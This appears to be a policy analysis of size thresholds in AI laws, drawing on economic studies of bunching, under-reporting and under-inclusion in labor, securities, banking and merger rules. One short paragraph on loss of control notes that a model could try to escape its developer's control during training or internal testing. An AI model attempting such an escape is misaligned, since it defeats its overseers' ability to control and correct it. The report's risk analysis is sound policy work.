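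Suppose a company licenses a model to 200 biology laboratories, and the model can give expert-level help with making a pathogen more contagious. Its 200 users are far below the thresholds of 10,000 in Annex XIII, 1 million in California and 45 million in the Digital Services Act. Lowering these thresholds enough to include the model would also bring in almost every AI product on the market.

The other criteria in Annex XIII could still help. They include test results and the model's types of input and output, with biological sequences given as an example. The Commission could designate the model on those grounds if it counts as general-purpose, but a model that works only with biological sequences might not.

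### Which harms grow with reach

The total harm from a product is roughly N × h, where N is the number of users and h is the average harm per user. The number of users is therefore a good guide to which products do the most total harm when h is fairly similar across products, but a poor one when h is close to zero for most products and very large for a few.

**Manipulation and bias** fit the first description. If a slanted chatbot changes the vote of one user in 1,000, it will probably change no votes among 200 users, but about 50,000 among 50 million. Röttger and colleagues argue that such effects need neither a very capable model nor a malicious user. They think these risks are almost certainly occurring already, though each is less severe than a catastrophe. Even here, h varies by service. A companion that people talk to for three hours a day can influence them more than a translation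 app can, and this is a good reason for a threshold as low as the one in China's draft.

When the risk is biased decisions about individuals, the number of people affected is a better measure than the number of users. An online lender with 12 employees counts as one business user of its scoring model, but a fault in that model could harm thousands of applicants.

The risk of **widespread failure** also grows with reach, but it depends on more than the number of users. If 300 hospitals rely on the same model to order medicines, an error could affect all of them at once, even though 300 is a small number of business customers. A regulator would need to know how much the hospitals depend on the model and whether they could quickly switch to another. Röttger and colleagues exclude use in critical settings like this from their definition of reach.

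**Help with a weapon** fits the second description. Most models give a would-be attacker no useful help, however popular they are. If a model can help, the danger grows with the number of users. Suppose one user in a million wants to build a biological weapon and could do so with the model's assistance. The chance of at least one such user among N randomly chosen users is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^N, or about 0.02% with 200 users and 63% with a million. This supports stricter safeguards as a dangerous model spreads, but does not justify exempting models with few users, because the 200 customers are not a random sample and the count excludes anyone who steals the weights.

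**Loss of control** depends even less on the number of users. More users may give a model more tools to act through and more chances to misbehave. But a model could try to escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, when it has no outside users and would fall below every threshold in this section.

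## What size thresholds have done in other fields of regulation

The state frontier laws are too new to give much direct evidence of how AI developers respond to a threshold, but labor, securities, banking and merger law have used size thresholds for decades. Economists have found that some companies near these thresholds limit their growth or underreport their size. They have also found harm from companies and deals that weren't trying to avoid a rule but weren't covered by it because the threshold was too high.

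### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of firms just below a threshold. If a law imposes duties at 50 employees and many firms have 49 while few have 50 to 55, some of the firms with 49 would probably be larger without the law.

To measure the excess, economists have to estimate how many firms would be just below the threshold if it did not exist. They can fit a smooth curve to firms farther from the threshold, use data from years without the threshold, or assume that firm sizes follow a known formula. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, took the first approach with a US threshold of $75 million in "public float", the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The paper sorted companies' annual reports into bins $1 million wide and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the bins from $66 million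 to $83 million. For 2003–2015, the curve predicted 1,121 reports between $66 million and $75 million. The data had 151 more, an excess of about 13%.

Estimating a rule's cost from the excess of firms just below its threshold requires an assumption about how much firms lose by staying small, because a firm stays below the threshold only if complying would cost it more. As Dharmapala points out, a small excess can therefore mean either that complying costs little or that staying small costs a lot.

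### French labor rules at 50 employees

The best-known case is France, where a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body representing staff) with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits and send the government monthly details of its labor contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these duties from tax records for 1995–2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main estimate uses data from the year 2000 on manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees.

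They assumed that firm sizes follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β. They estimated β at about 1.8, which implies only 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. The actual drop was much sharper. There were more firms than the power law predicts from about 46 employees up to 49, and fewer from 50 to about 59. Firms with 49 employees were three times as likely as firms with 47 to have the same headcount a year later (12% against 4%).

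Even beyond 59 employees, there were fewer firms of every size than the formula predicted. Garicano and colleagues infer from this lasting shortage that the duties cost more as a firm grows, like a 2.3% tax on the wages of the whole workforce. The model also gives a negative fixed cost of 0.94 of one worker's yearly wage, perhaps because the required record-keeping helps firms run better. At 50 employees, the total is about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage:

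50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21

By the same formula, the cost is about 1.4 yearly wages at 100 employees and 22 at 1,000.

Garicano and colleagues estimate a loss of 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages cannot fall enough to offset the cost of complying and about 140,000 jobs disappear. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%, almost all of it money firms spend on complying, which the researchers count as waste. The output lost because firms are the wrong size is only 0.02% of GDP. The 3.4% estimate therefore depends heavily on assuming that wages are rigid and that works councils and safety committees benefit nobody. Garicano and colleagues support the second assumption by noting that wages do not dip above the threshold, as they might if workers valued the extra protections, but they concede that fewer accidents could also save public money.

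### The problem of misreported size

The tax records give the headcount each employer declared. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated headcount from social security records, which list every employee's job and are much harder to manipulate. The spike at 49 employees disappeared in the recalculated data.

They then compared the two figures for each firm. Away from the threshold, about half of firms declared fewer employees than the social security records showed, often through carelessness, but near 50 employees the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to understate by exactly one, firms with 51 by exactly two, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49 each time. This pattern, which random errors would not produce, continued for firms more than 20 employees over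 the threshold.

Under-reporting also helped firms avoid the duties. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount reached 50. There was no jump at 50 in the recalculated data, even though the law used a measure closer to the recalculated headcount. Employees and outside unions could see the declared figure, which was public, but not the records needed to check it. Tax officials rarely checked it because it usually did not affect a firm's taxes.

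Even an honest count could be disputed. In one profit-sharing case, the two sides' auditors put the firm's workforce in November 2004 at 50.31 and 49.98 employees. The country's highest civil court settled the dispute in 2017.

Garicano and colleagues thought cheating was too risky to explain much, since France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy and colleagues reply that those inspectors look for undeclared workers, not for errors in this figure. Garicano and colleagues' own tests with social security data are a better defense. They gave similar cost estimates because the estimates depend mainly on the lasting shortage of larger firms, not on the spike. The possibility of cheating therefore makes the spike weak evidence that firms refuse to hire, but it does not settle how much the rules cost.

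Askenazy and colleagues accept that the duties cost firms money. Profits fell by about €1,100 per employee, or roughly €55,000 per firm, once a firm declared 50 employees. They attribute about €40,000 of that to works councils and profit-sharing, and much of this money goes to workers rather than being lost. Firms on both sides of the threshold grew at similar rates.

As in other fields, a threshold in an AI law works only as well as the figures used to apply it. The states' compute and revenue figures come from the developers, just as the Digital Services Act relies on user counts that platforms publish themselves.

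### US securities rules at $75 million

After accounting scandals at several large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess its internal financial controls and an outside auditor to confirm that assessment. Companies with less than $75 million in public float were at first exempt from both requirements, and Congress made the exemption from the second permanent in 2010.

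Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies with floats just above and just below $75 million in 2004. Companies so close to a threshold should be alike in other ways, but if some deliberately move below it, those that remain above may differ, for example because they have less to hide. Iliev therefore predicted each company's 2004 status from its 2002 float, which it could not have adjusted in response to the rule. In a sample of 301 companies, Section 404 led to more cautious earnings reports but imposed real costs, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. Market value includes the benefit of better accounts to a company's own shareholders, but not any wider benefit from greater trust in the market.

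Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used companies' avoidance of size thresholds as evidence of regulatory costs. They collected the public float of US listed companies from 1994 to 2018 and studied thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, each with its own exemptions. They compared the years when each threshold applied with the years when it did not. Companies bunched below all three, but only while the rules were in force, and did not bunch at amounts with no legal significance.

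Most companies reduced their float by paying more to shareholders and borrowing to replace the money. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter used to measure float. They didn't cut investment, but an earlier study by Gao, Wu and Zimmermann, which Dharmapala summarizes, found less investment among companies trying to stay below $75 million, so the effect on investment is disputed. Gao (2016) also found misreporting. In a sample of 716 companies, those facing higher costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered the reported float.

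To put a price on the rules, Ewens and colleagues assume that avoiding them gets more expensive the further a company has to shrink. In simplified form, the cost of avoidance is

c × z × (1 − T/z)²

where z is the float the company would otherwise choose, T is the threshold, and c reflects how much it costs to carry too much debt. A company that would naturally have $80 million in float has to cut 6% to reach $75 million, while one with $100 million has to cut 25%, at about 20 times the cost. The largest company that still bunches must be roughly indifferent between avoiding the rules and complying, so its avoidance cost equals the cost of the rules. The weak point is c, which comes from other research on corporate debt. If that figure is twice too high, so is the estimated cost of regulation, although the results held up when the authors tried a different cost function.

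According to a Columbia Business School summary of the later results, the rules cost companies near the thresholds 1.2–1.8% of their market value, and the median public company 4.3%. But regulatory costs explain only about 7.3% of the decline in the number of companies going public. Ewens doubts that companies keep avoiding the thresholds for long, and expects them to cross eventually.

Dharmapala is more skeptical that the burden is large. The bunching at $75 million occurred almost entirely in 2003–2009 and had virtually disappeared by 2010–2015, although the exemption still existed. Ewens and colleagues also find that total regulatory costs rose in the first few years after 2002 and then declined. A study of a law's first years can therefore overstate its lasting effect.

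The Securities and Exchange Commission may soon make these thresholds much less important. In May 2026, it proposed to require the auditor's confirmation only from companies with at least $2 billion in public float for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The proposal would also calculate float from an average share price, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* explains. Float now depends on the price on a single day, which is easier to influence.

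### Banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, set two main thresholds for banks. At $10 billion in assets, a bank was supervised by the new consumer-protection agency and faced a cap on the fees it earned when customers paid by debit card. At $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and yearly stress tests by the Federal Reserve, and it had to plan for its own failure.

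Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) compared banks just below these thresholds with other banks, before and after the act, and found that those just below slowed their growth in assets and lending. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of the rules from the number of banks bunched below each threshold, using the method that Ewens and colleagues later applied to listed companies. They found that the cost was substantial but much smaller than the banks reported. Lawmakers should expect AI developers to overstate the cost of a proposed duty in the same way.

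A threshold meant to spare small banks can encourage them to merge as well as to slow their growth. The fee cap roughly halved the average debit fee of the banks it covered, from about 44 cents to 24. A bank with 50 million card payments a year would therefore lose about $10 million a year by crossing $10 billion in assets, whether it ended up with $10.1 billion or $14 billion. This gives it a reason either to stay below the threshold or to merge with another bank and cross by a wide margin, so that the loss is spread over a larger business.

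The evidence at $50 billion is weaker because only a few dozen US banks were anywhere near that size, so one merger can noticeably change the count.

### Mergers below the reporting threshold

US companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a merger only if the deal is large enough. In 2001, the minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. The agencies could still challenge smaller deals but no longer received notice of them.

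In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with deals that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of that rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny.

Stapp objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) that the study did not show harm to competition. More mergers between rivals could raise prices, but they could also make firms more efficient. Wollmann's later research on dialysis clinics answers part of the objection. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt mergers concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion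 in benefits at a cost of $10 million. This 200-to-1 ratio may be much lower in other industries, because dialysis patients need treatment close to home, so a small deal can create a local monopoly.

Share prices offer broader evidence. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that buyers and their competitors both earn higher stock returns from mergers below the reporting threshold than from other mergers. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient would usually hurt its competitors, so higher returns for both suggest that investors expect weaker competition. Investors could also expect the competitors to become takeover targets.

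The merger studies concern a different effect from bunching. The law no longer required companies to report deals below the new threshold, so most of the companies didn't have to shrink or disguise a deal. The agencies also lost the reports they could have used to judge whether the new threshold was too high.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision under the Dodd-Frank Act from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 it chose lighter rules for most of them. Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for a higher threshold. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee in 2015 that the bank posed no systemic risk.

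| End of year | Silicon Valley Bank's assets | Position under the $50 billion threshold | Position after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $57 billion | Above | Below every threshold for stricter rules |
| 2019 | $71 billion | Above | Below every threshold for stricter rules |
| 2020 | $116 billion | Above | Lighter rules not yet in effect, because they used a four-quarter average |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Above | Lighter rules, with some still being phased in |
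| 2022 | $212 billion | Above | Lighter rules; first Federal Reserve stress test due in 2024 |

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion. The bank failed the next day, with requests for another $100 billion waiting. The government then treated the failure as a threat to the financial system and used a legal exception to guarantee all the bank's deposits, although Congress had placed the bank below the threshold for automatic strict supervision.

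The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair for Supervision Michael Barr and published in April 2023, blamed the bank's management first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to force the bank to fix them. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review concluded that the changes after 2018 had weakened the rules and encouraged less assertive supervision. Under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

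Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, rejected the conclusion that they had contributed to the failure. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, criticized the review because one board member alone had directed it. There are good reasons to doubt that the old threshold would have saved the bank. Supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses and had the power to act. The stress tests at the time mostly assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they might have missed losses from rising rates. The liquidity rules prepared banks for 30 days of withdrawals, but the run on this bank took two days.

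Still, the old rules would have required earlier tests and larger reserves. A shortfall in December would have given supervisors a formal reason to act three months before the run. The higher threshold probably made the failure more likely without being its main cause.

This case shows under-inclusion rather than bunching, since the bank nearly tripled in size in two years, which suggests it wasn't trying to stay small. Its total assets were also a poor measure of its risk, which came from nervous depositors and long-term bonds. Rapid growth made the problem worse because averaging and phase-in periods delayed the stricter rules. SB 53 creates a similar delay for a fast-growing AI developer because it uses the previous year's revenue.

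### Rules that depend on the hazard

Some safety laws apply to anyone who holds something dangerous, whatever the size of the company. In the United States, any person or institution that possesses, uses or transfers certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the federal government. The basic duties are the same for a three-person start-up holding Ebola virus as for a large drug company. The FBI screens everyone with access, and inspectors visit the laboratories.

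The rules exempt small amounts of toxins. A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, or 1,000 milligrams of the much less potent ricin, without registering. Live viruses and bacteria have no such exemption, because a tiny sample can multiply.

Chemical-safety rules work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires a risk-management plan from a site that has more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of ammonia in a single process. A town's water plant with four employees can therefore have duties that a software company with 40,000 employees does not. The EU's Seveso III Directive also adds up different substances with similar hazards. It divides the quantity of each one (q) by the threshold for that substance (Q), and the site is covered if

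q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

The lower threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but the directive still applies because the site's fractions of the two thresholds, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to 1.1.

Avoidance is also less harmful under these rules. A factory that avoids the plan by cutting its chlorine stock from 2,600 pounds to 2,400 has less chlorine to leak, although more frequent deliveries may move some of the risk onto the roads. By contrast, a French firm that declares 49 employees instead of 52 does not make anyone safer.

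The main weakness of these rules is that they depend on a list. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a small fertilizer company in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The company had a federal risk-management plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the agency's list. Likewise, the virus that causes COVID-19 is not a select agent, although some laboratory-made hybrids of it are. For a hazard-based law to work, someone must first recognize the danger, and inspectors must be able to detect it reliably. Inspectors can weigh chlorine and identify a virus, but they have no equally reliable way to measure a model's ability to help build a weapon.

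### What carries over to frontier AI

These studies show that companies respond to thresholds, that the response may be only on paper, and that danger can build up among companies and deals that regulators do not examine. None of the studies covers AI developers, so it is an inference that frontier developers will respond in the same way. The industry's small number of firms, their fast growth and the large gains from being ahead all affect that inference.

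Those gains make bunching unlikely among the leaders, though a follower might accept a small loss in performance to avoid even modest duties. If the largest training runs now take about 80 times the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, a leading developer would have to cut its compute by almost 99% to stay below it. A follower planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have to cut only 9%. If the relationship between compute and test scores that Mertens and colleagues measured holds over the whole range, the follower's cut would lower a score of 50% by less than one point, while the leader's would lower it to about 18%.

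Fast growth also limits bunching at the states' revenue threshold of $500 million. A laboratory whose sales triple every year goes from $450 million to $550 million in a little over two months, and holding sales down for long would cost it far more than writing a safety framework. A software company that has trained one large model and grows by 5% a year would take about four years to cover the same range, so it has more reason to keep its revenue below the threshold. The French and securities studies support this reasoning only indirectly, since most of the firms they covered were small and grew slowly.

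The merger and banking cases may be more relevant, because they don't depend on anyone trying to avoid a rule. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations without considering the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes an earlier law that failed this way. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital copying assuming people would use digital tape recorders, and its definition of a musical recording left out files on computer hard drives. A federal court later held that the act did not apply to an MP3 player that copied music from a computer.

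With so few firms, bunching would be hard to detect. Dharmapala found an excess of 13% among more than 1,100 expected observations. If ten models would normally fall just below the compute threshold, an excess of 13% would be about one model, while chance would typically move the count by three. A regulator would learn more by asking developers how they chose the size of a training run. But the three states do not require any information from developers below 10^26 operations, where the bunching would be.

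## How AI companies could stay below a line, and the rules against it

A developer can stay below a threshold by doing less of what the law counts, or by arranging its accounts, contracts and corporate structure so that the law counts less of it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies will respond to SB 53 by training models with just under 10^26 operations or by restructuring to keep revenue below $500 million. Ending a training run early makes the model slightly weaker, but restructuring the company does not change how dangerous the model is.

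### Stopping early and counting low

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If it had no duties until the run crossed the threshold, it could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and avoid the upper-tier duties with almost no loss in performance.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits this, as does New York's law, because a developer that intends to use more than 10^26 operations has duties from the first day of the run. A company that always planned to use 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, and it has not evaded the law, because its model used less compute. An outsider could not tell the two companies apart without planning documents, chip reservations or information from an employee.

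Training in stages doesn't work for a single developer either, because all three states add later fine-tuning to the total.

Companies can more easily undercount their compute because the states have not settled how to treat crashed runs, discarded samples and similar items. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit this uncertainty to keep models just under a threshold. Regulators might respond by auditing training practices, which would burden everyone without a matching gain in safety. Outside estimates would catch only large errors, so they could miss a developer near the threshold, which may need to hide only 10% of its compute.

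The laws penalize false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a safety framework, but these bans do not mention compute or revenue. A false compute figure might count as a misleading statement about risk. However, the laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, and vague rules for counting compute make that defense easier to use.

California's civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so a company with $200 million in revenue could hide a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations without risking it. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

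New York's March 2026 amendments removed one rule against avoidance, the clause on distilled models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes that clause.

Whether the EU counts the original model's compute toward a distilled version is disputed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that it counts toward both distilled versions and quantized ones, which store the same weights less precisely. That seems to conflict with the Commission's counting rules, which exclude the training of an original model used in distillation. A provider that relied on distillation to stay below 10^25 FLOP would be taking a legal risk.

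### Dividing the training or the revenue

A company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then pay a contractor to add another 3 × 10^25. Neither company would have used 10^26 operations alone. The amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and the Illinois General Assembly used the same phrase. Either state could therefore treat the two companies as one developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

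SB 53 contains no such phrase. California would have to argue that the contractor's operations belong to the company that ordered them, which is plausible but untested. The state might also struggle to find witnesses, because the September 2025 amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

A drawback of this route is that the company must trust an outsider with its weights and perhaps its training methods. The phrase about acting in concert would not cover a start-up that retrains a model it downloaded if the start-up and the model's original developer had no common plan.

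Staying below a revenue line by keeping revenue in a separate company is harder, because all three states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. If a holding company owns a laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a sales company with $700 million, the laboratory's total is $750 million, the same as if it held the sales contracts itself.

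The rules are weak because the laws don't define "control". A laboratory could license its model exclusively to an independent cloud company for $300 million a year, while the cloud company sells access for $2 billion. If the cloud company owns 40% of the laboratory and appoints a minority of its directors, lawyers could argue either way about whether it controls the laboratory. If it owns no share of the laboratory, the laboratory is clearly in the lower tier. But the laboratory would give up much of the profit and its direct relationship with customers, so few companies would do this for the legal benefit alone.

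New York's ownership disclosures reveal some of these structures. A large frontier developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. A developer that doesn't file a statement, or doesn't correct a false one, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

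But only large frontier developers file the statement, so it helps the state trace a group that admits to being above the threshold much more than one that has arranged to stay below it. The state must publish a list of filers, so a competitor or former employee could notice a missing name. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office may also require additional reporting. The office could ask for compute totals, though its power over a company that says the law doesn't apply is less certain.

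### Licensing a model or releasing it elsewhere

Under the American laws, a company that licenses its finished model to another firm is still the frontier developer, and "deploy" includes making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Licensing the model can therefore itself trigger the transparency report.

An outright sale leaves a larger gap. An unaffiliated buyer has trained nothing, so it isn't a frontier developer, no matter how widely it offers the model. The seller must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but it could argue that a model it has sold is no longer its own. New York would learn of the transfer if the seller was a large frontier developer, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to report a later incident.

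According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model first supplied outside the EU counts as placed on the EU market once another company builds it into a system sold there. Freshfields explains that the original developer is generally still the provider, unless it has clearly excluded such use. If it has, the company that built the system becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

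A Californian laboratory can avoid the EU's duties with a license that forbids European use. If a customer ignores the license, the customer must document and evaluate a model it did not train, and it may not be able to get the information it needs. The laboratory gives up the European market, which is probably unacceptable to a leading company but bearable for one with few European customers.

A company gains less by leaving a single American state. It could escape the RAISE Act by training in Texas and blocking New York users, but would still face nearly the same duties in California and Illinois. Connecticut has adopted the same two thresholds for its AI whistleblower protections, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

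### Routes around the other triggers

The remaining triggers offer cheaper routes, mostly through classification.

| Trigger | How a company could avoid it | Main cost to the company | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Start the run when rental prices dip, or choose a favorable price index | Delay | Chip-hours and published prices |
| AI research spending | Assign chips and engineers to ordinary products, or divide spending among companies | Complicated accounts | Budgets, payroll and chip use |
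| Number of employees | Use agency workers, or divide the business | Agency fees and less control over staff | Payroll and tax records |
| Number of users | Count only one function, or divide a service into several | Little for a narrow count, more for a split | Server logs and traffic estimates |
| Use in consequential decisions | Have an employee approve the tool's result | Staff time | How often the employee departs from the result |

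A company that counts its users narrowly is not always evading the rules. OpenAI counts only the users of ChatGPT's search feature, which follows the scope of the Digital Services Act, and that count still passed the threshold. The Zalando judgment discourages companies from using vaguer claims to justify a narrow count.

### Would evasion be obvious?

The legal tools that Ball and Ramakrishnan would use against a company that divides its research spending come from four fields:

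- **Veil piercing**, from company law, lets a court hold owners responsible when they have abused the legal separation between themselves and their company.
- **Substantive consolidation**, from bankruptcy law, pools the assets and debts of related companies as if they were one.
- **The integrated enterprise test**, from labor law, treats separate companies as a single employer if they share management, operations, ownership and control of staff.
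- **Common control tests**, from banking regulation, look at who can direct a company. In US bank holding company law, owning 25% of a class of voting shares is enough.

The banking test would be the most useful addition to the frontier laws because it sets a numerical threshold, which "control" lacks. The cloud company with a 40% stake would clearly be an affiliate. The drawback is that a start-up with one frontier model would enter the upper tier if a large technology group owned 25% of it, because the group's revenue would count even though the start-up cannot spend it. Veil piercing is a weaker safeguard because courts use it sparingly and after the fact, when a dangerous model might already be in use.

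Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that evasion would be particularly obvious in this industry, since so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Their argument gets some support from a 2024 deal in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and licensed its models instead of buying the company. Within months, the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly examining whether Microsoft had structured the deal this way to avoid merger review. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger anyway, then cleared it.

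The argument is weaker for companies that nobody is watching. A trading firm might train a large model for its own use and never announce it. A mid-sized software company might divide one project between two subsidiaries without journalists noticing. If the number of models above the states' threshold grows as Epoch AI expects, many of their developers will not be well known.

Journalists would notice if a leading laboratory split in two, but they could not see whether it had left a tenth of its reinforcement learning out of its compute total. Employees are the best hope of exposing such an omission. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only those who work on safety incidents, but the law preserves the state's general protection for other employees who report violations, which would include an engineer who tracks compute or an accountant who books revenue.

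There appears to be no documented case of an AI company limiting a training run or its revenue, or arranging its structure, to stay below one of these thresholds and avoid a duty. Neither Brookings nor Ball and Ramakrishnan name one. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that companies don't do this, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and a successful case would leave little trace.

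Companies have varied their releases by jurisdiction. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 under terms that withheld the image-processing versions from people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable regulation in Europe, but the dispute was reportedly over training on Europeans' data, not a size threshold.

### A company with $480 million in revenue

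Suppose a software company has trained one frontier model and sells $480 million a year. It could sell another $30 million, which would put it in the upper tier at $510 million. There seems to be no published figure for the cost of complying with that tier's rules, so assume it is $2 million a year, with $1.25 million for five employees who maintain the safety framework and $750,000 for the auditor that Illinois requires from 2028.

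If the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the $30 million adds $6 million in profit. After subtracting the $2 million, the company is $4 million better off crossing the threshold than staying at $480 million.

That comparison flatters the law, because the company doesn't have to stay at $480 million. It can sell another $20 million and stop at exactly $500 million, since the upper tier starts only above that figure. The threshold therefore affects only the last $10 million of sales, which brings in $2 million, exactly the cost of complying. In general, a company gains by stopping at the threshold if

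m × (R − $500 million) < C

where R is the revenue it could otherwise reach, m is its profit on each extra dollar and C is the yearly cost of the upper tier.

| Profit on extra sales | Profit on all $30 million | Profit on the last $10 million | Best choice if compliance costs $2 million | Best choice if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 million | $1 million | Stop at $500 million | Stop at $500 million |
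| 20% | $6 million | $2 million | No difference | Stop at $500 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $5 million | Cross | No difference |

The incentive to stay below the threshold is strong only for companies whose revenue would otherwise be just above it. If the threshold is $500 million, compliance costs $2 million and the profit margin is 20%, a company that could reach $550 million in revenue would give up $10 million in profit to save $2 million.

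Delaying a contract is more tempting than refusing customers. If the company can start a $10 million contract in January instead of December, it loses very little and stays in the lower tier for another year. Accounting rules limit this, because revenue normally counts when a company delivers the service, not when it sends the bill. But a company can often choose when delivery begins.

A dishonest company might cross the threshold and not disclose it. In New York, a missing ownership statement would cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, and the first civil penalty is at most $1 million. Together these are less than the assumed cost of complying. But a missing framework and a missing risk summary could count as separate violations, and each violation after the first could bring a penalty of up to $3 million. False accounts would also cause trouble with lenders, investors and the tax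 authorities.

### Cliffs, slopes and averages

One dollar of revenue over the upper-tier line brings the whole $2 million cost. A legislature could soften this jump by phasing in the duties, giving companies a grace period to comply or averaging revenue over several years. The table applies each option to the software company and to a laboratory whose revenue grows from $100 million to $300 million to $900 million in three years. For simplicity, the grace period covers all the upper-tier duties.

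| Design | What the software company saves by stopping at $500 million | Laboratory's position after its $900 million year |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff based on last year's revenue | $2 million a year | All duties |
| Cost rises evenly from zero at $500 million to $2 million at $700 million | $100,000 a year | All duties |
| Cliff with a 90-day grace period | About $1.5 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | All duties after 90 days |
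| Cliff based on a three-year average | $2 million a year once its average would pass $500 million | No upper-tier duties, because its average is $433 million |

**Graduated duties** do the most to remove the incentive to stay below a line, because the software company would give up $2 million in profit to save $100,000. They are harder to write, because duties such as audits can't be increased a little at a time. A workable version would add duties in steps, such as a published framework at $500 million, an outside review every three years at $700 million and a yearly audit at $1 billion. Each step would still create a smaller incentive to stay below it. SB 53's lower tier is already such a step.

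**A grace period** mainly helps an honest company prepare. Illinois gives a developer at least 90 days after it first qualifies before it must hire an auditor. This avoids a rushed audit but barely changes a company's incentive to stay below the line. The states also provide a grace period in effect by using the previous year's revenue.

**A multi-year average** makes delaying sales less useful. To lower a three-year average by $10 million, the software company would have to postpone $30 million of sales, and those sales would still raise the next average. But averaging doesn't stop a company from permanently holding sales down, and it exempts the fast-growing laboratory while its reach is expanding most quickly.

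An average would do less harm as a test for leaving the upper tier than for entering it. A company could enter after one year above $500 million and leave only when its three-year average fell below that figure. The laboratory would then have full duties after its $900 million year, and a company already in the upper tier could not leave by postponing a few contracts. However, a company whose sales collapsed would have to keep paying for audits for another year or two, when it could least afford them.

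## Dangerous models and developers that the triggers miss

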